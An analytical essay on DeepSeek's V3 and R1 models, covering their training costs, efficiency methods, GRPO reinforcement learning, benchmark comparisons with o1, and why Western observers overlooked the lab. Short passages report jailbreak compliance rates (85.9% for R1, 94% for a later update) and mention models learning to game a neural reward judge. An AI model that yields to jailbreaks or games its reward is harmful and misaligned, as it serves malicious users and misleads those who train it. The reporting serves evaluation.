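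Thorbecke mostly blamed prejudice. She argued that American technology leaders believed only they could lead, that xenophobia underlay this belief, and that there was "an entrenched bias that China just copies". *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (American Affairs, 2026) likewise argues that too many American observers thought, "against available evidence", that China was incapable of breakthroughs, though it adds that people overstated DeepSeek's technical advances.

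Many people believed that Chinese labs copied, and The New York Times had misdescribed 01.AI's model in a way that fitted this belief. It is harder to show that the belief made people ignore DeepSeek. Triolo and Schaefer overlooked the company even though they rated other Chinese labs highly. Chinese businesses and users also tended to leave DeepSeek out of their comparisons, according to the forum writer, and Western prejudice can't explain that.

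A fair test for prejudice would compare DeepSeek with an equally good and quiet Western lab. The nearest candidate is Mistral, a French start-up whose open models drew more online discussion than DeepSeek's. The forum writer thought DeepSeek's reports were much more informative than Mistral's. But Mistral had founders from Meta and Google and a valuation of $6.2 billion, either of which would have attracted attention without any prejudice.

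Thorbecke also mentioned the language barrier, separate social media and the shrinking number of foreign reporters in China. These may explain why Liang's interview took four months to appear in English, but not the neglect of DeepSeek's technical reports, which the company published in English. DeepSeek's own reticence was probably a bigger obstacle. The forum writer counted about 70 posts from the company on Twitter by the summer of 2024, all of them announcing models or answering basic questions, and its researchers said almost nothing online. Thorbecke suggested that Chinese entrepreneurs had learned to avoid publicity after the government's crackdown on technology companies.

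Distrust and prejudice can only have affected people who had heard of DeepSeek. Economists and political scientists hardly mentioned the company on Bluesky before 27 January, and the simpler explanation is that they had never come across it. Distrust better explains the programmers and AI researchers who saw the test scores and took no further interest.

### Hindsight and the "open secret"

Even the people who praised V2 did not predict R1. Clark compared V2 with the open models Llama 3, Mixtral and DBRX, and in his heading he called it the best programming model "in its class". SemiAnalysis thought V2 was not far behind GPT-4, then 14 months old, but ended by saying that it had been playing devil's advocate in arguing against OpenAI. The forum writer, who was more enthusiastic than either, wrote that DeepSeek had changed a "maximally skeptical" view of China's prospects only "a bit". None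 of them could have named o1 as a model DeepSeek would match, since OpenAI did not announce o1, its first reasoning model, until September.

Some of the praise also grew stronger as others repeated it. Clark had joked that DeepSeek must have hired "inscrutable wizards", meaning engineers who understand CUDA, Nvidia's notoriously difficult programming software. In the later English translation of the introduction to Liang's July interview, this became a group of "unfathomable geniuses". SemiAnalysis had called V2's paper probably the best of the year "in terms of information and details shared", but the interview left out that qualification. Readers who know these remarks only from the interview will think Silicon Valley was more impressed than it was.

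In November, before the full R1 or o1 was out, ChinaTalk wrote in an introduction that DeepSeek's "latest R1 model" had just outperformed o1. It was referring to R1-Lite-Preview and o1-preview. ArnoldIT repeated the statement, and a similar slip makes it look like a prediction about the full models. R1-Lite-Preview was still a warning, and a much more specific one than anything people had written about V2.

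Calvello's evidence has a different weakness because he collected it after January 2025 by looking for people who had noticed DeepSeek. One of his examples is an obscure blog that he says predicted the company's abilities in mid-2024. The passage he quotes calls DeepSeek "a game-changer" that will play a crucial role in the future of AI, a description that would fit almost any AI company.

According to Triolo and Schaefer, about 50 Chinese companies were developing models in 2024, and many of them had admirers. Triolo and Schaefer singled out SenseTime, an older company known for facial recognition, and considered its return as a major player significant. According to a Chinese ranking, its newest model had beaten GPT-4 Turbo on two tests. People now quote Clark and SemiAnalysis as having shown foresight because DeepSeek released the model that shook the markets, but they would be quoting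 Triolo and Schaefer's passage if SenseTime had released it.

To avoid this bias, someone would have to collect what Western specialists wrote about Chinese AI in mid-2024, regardless of who turned out to be right, and count how many discussed DeepSeek. Nobody appears to have done this. Among the accounts from May and June 2024 described here, SemiAnalysis, Clark, the Financial Times and Thorbecke wrote about the company. Triolo and Schaefer left it out, as did Eric Schmidt when he described the Chinese companies that were training large models. Writers who mentioned DeepSeek are overrepresented in this group because later writers went looking for them.

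## What V3 cost to train and whether that broke the trend

DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure by multiplying the GPU-hours of V3's final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the total into three stages.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
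| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension enabled the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and post-training taught it to answer questions and follow instructions. The rental cost is hypothetical, because DeepSeek describes the 2,048 H800s as its own cluster. It did not report what it paid for them.

In the next sentence, DeepSeek wrote that the total left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment trains a model with one component changed or removed to see what it contributes. One experiment in the same report gives an idea of the cost. Before using 8-bit arithmetic for V3, the engineers tested it on two smaller models, one about the size of V2. They trained each on roughly a trillion tokens and compared the results with 16-bit versions. At V2's published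 training speed, the larger 16-bit run alone would have cost about $350,000, or 6% of V3's stated cost.

During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in its R1 series. The 5,000 hours listed for this stage also don't include training that model, and the table has no separate line for it.

### Checking the GPU-hours

After R1 came out, some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. A short calculation tests this:

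GPU-hours = (operations per token × tokens) ÷ (operations per second per chip × 3,600)

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek put V3's training at 250 billion operations per token. Their figure is slightly higher than the 222 billion given by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter because it includes the attention step. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The researchers also report that each H800 performed 385 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that rate, the run would take 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the published figure for pretraining.

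This shows only that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another. A better test is to use the speed at which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to Lockwood's *Llama 3.1*, and used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. Zhao and colleagues put Llama at 2,448 billion operations per token, so Meta's chips averaged 344 trillion operations a second. The H100 and H800 are equally fast at this arithmetic. At Meta's speed, V3's pretraining would have taken 3.0 million GPU-hours and cost about $6 million.

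Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found no evidence of underreporting and considered the published hours, if anything, high for such a model. It estimated that the chips ran at about 23% of their maximum 8-bit speed. The true share was probably nearer 18%, because Epoch AI assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. The technology newsletter Stratechery put the cluster's maximum speed at 3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, fast enough to finish pretraining in 11 days. DeepSeek took nearly 55 days, so its claim does not require implausibly fast chips.

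Outsiders can count V3's parameters by downloading the model, but they can't confirm how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much text, pretraining would have cost about $11 million, still less than a fifth of what Llama's GPU-hours would cost at the same rental rate.

### What V3 added to V2

V3 kept V2's multi-head latent attention and mixture of experts. Most layers now had 256 experts, from which the router picked eight, plus one shared expert. Training took about 40% fewer GPU-hours than would be expected from V2's figures, mainly because DeepSeek's engineers made the chips calculate faster and spend less time idle.

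Chips can in theory do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values. The usual solution is to scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest just fits, but a single extreme value can then squeeze the rest towards zero. DeepSeek instead scaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time, so an extreme value affected only its own group.

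The H800 was a second source of error because it kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In one test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. The engineers therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive steps, such as attention and the router, in higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

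The waiting came from moving tokens between chips. Without special measures, this would have taken V3's chips about as much time as calculation. Epoch AI estimated that sending all the tokens to their experts once per layer would have taken 11 days over the network between servers, and training requires several such exchanges. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the work so that chips could process one batch while sending another. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic.

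V3 also has a new way of keeping its experts equally busy. A router left alone tends to favour a few experts, so some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance, called an auxiliary loss, to the error that training tries to reduce. A strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text, because training then has two competing goals. DeepSeek gave each expert i an adjustable bias b_i, and the router picks the experts with the highest values of

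s_i + b_i

where s_i is the score that measures how well the expert suits the token. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their results count. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty as well, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

The last main addition was multi-token prediction. During training, a small extra module predicts the token after the next one, so the model learns more from each position in the text. After training, developers can discard the module or use it to speed up text generation. Zhao and colleagues report that its predictions are right 80 to 90% of the time, which makes V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

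Some of this was already known in the industry. DeepSeek credits multi-token prediction to earlier work by Gloeckle and colleagues, and SemiAnalysis wrote that leading American labs had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. Those labs had not published how they did it for a model of this size, but DeepSeek explained its method in enough detail for others to copy. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in Interconnects, a newsletter by a researcher at the American institute Ai2, estimated that only three to five other labs had done many of these things well.

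### Why Llama took eleven times as long

The figures above also show why Llama 3.1 405B needed so many more GPU-hours than V3.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | V3 | Llama divided by V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion | 9.8 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Operations per chip per second | 344 trillion | 385 trillion | 0.89 |
| GPU-hours (pretraining only for V3) | 30.84 million | 2.664 million | 11.6 |

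Almost all of the difference comes from V3's sparse design, which uses fewer operations per token. V3's chips ran only 12% faster than Meta's, and the engineers had to work hard to reach even that speed because there was so much traffic between servers.

V3 also did better than Meta's model on Epoch AI's index, with about a tenth of the computation. DeepSeek-V3 scores 132 on the current version of the index, and Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives Meta's model 128. V3's score is about four points lower than in the figures used earlier for its lag.

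Comparing V3 with Llama makes American labs look less efficient than they probably were. Lockwood notes that Meta deliberately avoided a mixture of experts, while Stratechery describes GPT-4 as one. People made the comparison because Meta had published its GPU-hours and OpenAI and Anthropic had not.

### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

A company that wanted to repeat V3's final run would need 2,048 chips. At $30,000 each, the market price Interconnects gives for an H100, they would cost $61 million, eleven times V3's stated cost. The company would also need staff and experiments to work out what to build. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors.

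On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s. It put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

SemiAnalysis did not name its sources, and it keeps its detailed analysis in a model it sells to customers. It expressed more confidence in a much lower figure, that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. Repetition has also made the number 50,000 look better supported than it is. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, spoke of 50,000 H100s, and Stratechery guessed that he was repeating a November 2024 estimate by SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said 50,000 H100s in interviews, then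 corrected this to a mix of Hopper chips.

The correction matters because an H20 has only about 15% of an H800's processing performance. If the other 30,000 chips were all H20s, the whole stock would have equalled about 24,500 H800s. The 10,000 H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate are the most doubtful part, since the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell that chip to China without a licence. Stratechery argued that DeepSeek probably wouldn't have worked so much on overcoming the H800's slow links if it had had plenty of H100s. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000. DeepSeek may have had other chips elsewhere, but this is direct evidence that the export controls restricted it.

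The cost of developing V3 lies somewhere between the cost of its final run and the company's total spending. Interconnects guessed that pretraining experiments took two to four times as much computation as the published run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final runs for their released models. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese labs. The table applies these shares to V3 to give a second estimate.

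| What is counted | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $5.6 million | V3 report |
| Final run and pretraining experiments | $17–28 million | Interconnects |
| All research computing, if V3's final run was a typical share | $25–58 million | Denain and Wu |
| One year of running the company | About $500 million | Interconnects |
| Servers bought over several years | About $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis |

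These estimates are compatible because they cover different costs. The servers ran many experiments, trained other models, served users and remained in use after V3, so charging all $1.6 billion to V3 would be as misleading as treating $5.6 million as the cost of the company.

### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure for the final run but denied that it was extraordinary. Labs constantly find ways to get the same ability from less computation, and he guessed that this cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model, had cost "a few $10M's to train" and was trained seven to ten months before V3. At that rate, he expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a quarter to a third as much by January.

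He also considered V3 worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o, by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in computation. Since a weaker model should cost even less to train, he concluded that V3 could have cost eight times less than the American models and still be "on trend".

Amodei had reasons to play down V3. He runs a competitor, and he wrote that his main goal in the essay was to defend export controls, which would look less effective if a Chinese lab had made a unique breakthrough. He also gave only an approximate cost for Sonnet and refused to give an exact one. Willison wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a commentary on the essay, that he had not seen even the approximate cost published before. Still, Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and said it should have made people take notice a month earlier.

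His factor of eight is too high by his own figures. At fourfold a year, costs fall by a factor of

4^(t/12)

after t months, which is 2.2 after seven months and 3.2 after ten. Doubling this for the handicap gives 4.5 to 6.3. He reached eight by counting a full year, although V3's training had finished before he wrote.

The rate of four is easier to defend. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives threefold a year for better algorithms and 1.3-fold for cheaper hardware, which multiply to 3.9. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which found 2.83, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on a 2024 study for its range of two to six. In later work on AI tests, Ho and colleagues found sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold.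 *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from three to 60. Amodei's guess is therefore reasonable, but no one knows the rate well, and several of the sources that support it share an author.

The table shows how much cheaper V3 should have been than Sonnet at three of these rates.

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving after 7 to 10 months | With Amodei's handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.9 to 2.5 times | 3.8 to 5.0 times |
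| Fourfold | 2.2 to 3.2 times | 4.5 to 6.3 times |
| Sixfold | 2.8 to 4.5 times | 5.7 to 8.9 times |

If "a few" tens of millions means $20 to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3's final run. With the handicap, that range is consistent with any of the three rates. Without it, V3 cost between a quarter and nine-tenths of what a fourfold trend predicts.

The handicap is the weakest part of the argument. Ho and colleagues' estimate of how ability grows with computation implies that halving the computation should lower a model's score on Epoch AI's public index by about three points. Sonnet scored 130 when it came out in June 2024 and 133 after an update in October, and GPT-4o scored 128. V3 scored 132, which was two points above the June Sonnet that Amodei was describing rather than three points below it. He said Sonnet was much better at real-world programming, which the index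 may not capture. Results on individual tests were mixed. V3 beat the October Sonnet by 65% to 57% on the hardest problems in MATH but lost by 19% to 41% on SimpleBench, a test of conceptual reasoning.

Comparing V3 with V2 measures DeepSeek's own progress without relying on Sonnet's undisclosed training cost. Training V3 took about three times as many operations as training V2, which should have raised the score by about four points, but it rose by 11. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the other seven points correspond to a fivefold gain in efficiency in less than eight months, whereas a trend of fourfold gains a year predicts a 2.4-fold gain in that time. This suggests that DeepSeek was improving faster than the trend, although V2's score is uncertain by several points and V3 also benefited from the reasoning model it learned from.

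A lab also doesn't keep up with the trend automatically. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help more as models grow, so the gains depended on ever larger computing budgets. If that is right, a lab with a small computing budget should gain less than average. DeepSeek matched or beat the trend with a tenth of the computation Meta had used.

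### What V3 showed about Chinese efficiency

V3 refuted the belief that a Chinese lab could not train a leading model cheaply. Six months earlier, Liang Wenfeng had estimated that the best Chinese labs were at a disadvantage of a factor of four. After V3, Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, that is a disadvantage of a factor of two. Neither estimate is precise, and V3 is weak evidence about other Chinese labs. But Amodei, who had every reason to find fault, also accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American models at a lower cost. He thought V3 was significant because the first company to demonstrate the expected saving was Chinese, which had "never happened before".

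The popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions was wrong because it compared the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies. Sonnet's final run cost perhaps four to nine times as much as V3's, not hundreds of times as much. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about $500 million of it on final runs. If Interconnects was right that running DeepSeek cost about $500 million a year, the whole company spent perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing alone. That large difference also counts against Amodei's statement that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs.

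Some corrections went too far. SemiAnalysis called the $6 million figure "wrong", and Interconnects wrote that "the cited numbers are not yet true". After a reader pointed out that DeepSeek had itself listed what its figure excluded, Interconnects added a note saying that its statement referred to the public's reaction.

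## What R1 could do and how much of it was new

On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.2% of the problems and OpenAI's o1 solved 79.2%. R1, which DeepSeek released 25 days after V3, solved 79.8%. This jump is the best evidence that the shock of January 2025 came from a new capability, since nobody could have calculated R1's score from DeepSeek's earlier reports. But R1 was weaker outside mathematics and programming contests, and DeepSeek had already published part of the method and put a forerunner online.

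### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It started from the pretrained V3 and skipped the usual next stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and trained it by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The program compared final answers with known ones in mathematics and ran code on test cases in programming. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because in long training runs a model learns to write answers that such a judge overrates.

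The training method was GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek had published in February 2024 in its DeepSeekMath report. For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers and the program scores them. Each answer i then gets an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a model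 that can already solve some of the problems.

Training then adjusts the weights to increase

average of min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

where ρ_i is the updated model's probability of writing answer i divided by the old model's. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The clip function keeps ρ_i between the two limits, so the model gains nothing from making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely in one update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving away.

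The standard method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict how much reward a half-finished answer will earn. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward, so it doesn't need the second network. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a small model, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was that it used less memory and computation.

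R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, producing about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the gain came after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%.

The model's answers also grew longer, and it checked its work more. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed without being taught. But V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so reinforcement learning may mostly have strengthened habits the model already had. DeepSeek itself writes that this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

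### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, again starting from V3's pretrained weights. The table gives the scores after each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another AI model judges answers to everyday requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
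| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and everyday requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

For the first stage's examples, DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct answers, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. For the third stage, the model from the second stage wrote many answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, translation and factual questions, some of them from V3's fine-tuning data.

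R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, at 71.5% compared with 75.8%. The later training stages mainly extended the model's usefulness from problems with checkable answers to ordinary work.

### R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

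| Test | What it contains | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, easier | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
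| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1's narrow leads mean little. The two AIME papers of 2024 have 30 problems in total, so R1's 0.6-point lead is less than a fifth of one problem. The tie on SWE-bench is weak evidence about reasoning, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 50.8%. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software repair because each check takes too long. R1's deficits on SimpleQA and Aider-Polyglot are much larger than its leads. R1 also could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it did worse when a prompt included worked examples.

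Leaked questions do not explain R1's mathematics scores. DeepSeek removed training text that shared long word sequences with test questions, but it admits that this misses paraphrases. So it also tested R1 on a 2025 AIME exam released after R1's training. On average, R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems, o1 solved 12.0 and V3 solved 3.3.

R1 was far worse than o1 at resisting misuse. When DeepSeek combined harmful questions with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and o1 12.1%. A filter in DeepSeek's own service cut R1's rate to 4.3%, mostly by refusing to answer, but people who downloaded the weights did not get the filter.

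### Tests by outsiders

Some independent results were available before Nvidia's shares fell. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in a Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for answer length and formatting. Epoch AI also judged R1 on par with o1 on benchmarks.

R1 did less well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles designed to make memorised knowledge of little use. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 15.8%, while o1 scored 20.5%, 31% or 35%, depending on how long it reasoned. ARC Prize called R1 competitive with o1, which is fair only for o1's lowest setting. o1 was the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time, but the company had announced a much stronger one, o3, in December, and ARC Prize had measured an early version at 75.7% or more.

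The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined R1 and two later DeepSeek models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". The comparison has little bearing on whether R1 matched o1 in January, because it was between DeepSeek's V3.1 and American models that included GPT-5, released seven months after R1. CAISI's safety results support DeepSeek's own. With a common jailbreak, the May 2025 update of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

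### How long DeepSeek took to catch up

The table counts the days between OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek's.

| OpenAI model | DeepSeek model | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 |

The figure of 69 days holds only for some subjects. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2024) claimed that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. A forum post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, described the model as weaker on other tasks. One commenter found that it matched o1-preview on school competition problems but was worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues used, catching up took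 eight and a half months, still much less than the 14 months for GPT-4.

R1-Lite-Preview changed the mind of at least one attentive reader, who wrote in the forum post that they had thought Chinese companies were "at least a year behind the frontier" and now did not know what to think.

Catching up was faster this time mainly because the new kind of training was cheap. DeepSeek reported using 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3's final run. The two training runs together took less than 12 days on 512 chips, whereas V3 took eight weeks on four times as many. A lab could repeat a run of that size several times in two months.

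The $294,000 does not cover DeepSeek's earlier research, which included trials on a model with 30 billion parameters and two approaches that failed. One rewarded each reasoning step separately, and the other searched through possible steps as DeepMind's Go programs search through moves. DeepSeek published the $294,000 figure only in September 2025, so nobody could have used it to judge R1 in January.

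Amodei gave a similar explanation at the time. He wrote that AI companies had spent so little on this kind of reinforcement learning that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought "huge gains". He called this a "crossover point" at which any company with a strong pretrained model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected the opportunity to close once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. No Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, which fits this forecast.

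DeepSeek's experiments show why the pretrained model mattered. Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved a great deal. The 230-billion-parameter model was V2, so by May 2024 DeepSeek had published both GRPO and a model large enough to use it on. It had also mentioned in January 2024 that reinforcement learning improved its models' reasoning. A careful reader could have known DeepSeek was working on this but had no evidence before November that the result would rival OpenAI's best.

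### Was R1-Zero the real advance?

Amodei considered R1 "much less interesting from an innovation or engineering perspective" than V3, because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. Two days after the market fall, ARC Prize wrote that R1-Zero was "significantly more important than R1". It argued that human experts are a bottleneck if they have to write or label the reasoning examples, and R1-Zero had learned without any. R1-Zero scored 14% on ARC Prize's puzzles, almost as much as R1, and its reasoning on them was nearly always coherent.

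ARC Prize went too far in describing this as a path to training with "zero human bottlenecks". R1-Zero still needed questions with known answers, and it had learned language and mathematics from text mostly written by people. It was also poor at ordinary tasks, scoring 46.6% on a test of following formatting instructions, compared with 86.1% for V3. ARC Prize itself concluded that a model needs fine-tuning on examples to reason well across many subjects.

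A commenter under a copy of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether the large labs had already known what R1-Zero showed or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. Outsiders could not tell, because OpenAI had not published how it trained o1. If OpenAI had used the same method, R1-Zero's method was new only to the public. Even so, R1-Zero changed what other researchers could do. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that almost all 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 "one way or another".

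### What was new to users

Most people who tried R1 in January had never used a reasoning model, and they were often struck by things that had little to do with its training method. R1 displayed its reasoning as it wrote, while OpenAI showed only a summary, according to The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China*. Amodei suspected that this was one of the main reasons for the attention. He also called R1 the first model to show its reasoning, but R1-Lite-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which Google released on 19 December 2024, had already done so. Neither attracted much notice outside the field, so visible reasoning alone cannot explain the reaction to R1.

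The price difference was easier to grasp. VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* listed o1 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and R1 at $0.55 and $2.19, which made o1 about 27 times as expensive. R1's chat version was free, whereas in November OpenAI had allowed paying subscribers only 30 messages a week with o1-preview. The gap reflects OpenAI's profit margin as well as both companies' costs, so it doesn't show that R1 was 27 times as efficient.

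R1 also came with open weights under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use and change the model commercially. DeepSeek (2025) explicitly permitted developers to train other models on R1's outputs. The smallest of the six distilled models released alongside R1 had 1.5 billion parameters and solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open model. NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of R1's downloads a month after release, although it was more capable than earlier open models.

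### The distillation charge

If DeepSeek had trained R1 on o1's outputs, R1 would be weaker evidence of what a Chinese lab could do by itself. In January 2025, news reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI suspected it had. DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a lab can gain from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning alone, but 72.6% after training on examples produced with R1.

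DeepSeek answered the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It stated in *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's pretraining text consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not added such answers on purpose.

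To show that its method worked without examples from o1, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to an Alibaba mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1-preview came out. The trained model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version solved 7.9%. This shows that a model can learn to reason better without such examples, though 22.3% is far below R1's 80%.

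The referees could not settle whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's examples. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure it had not, but other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested to him that DeepSeek had not needed those examples. Another, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". But DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper, so outsiders cannot check whether it included OpenAI's examples.

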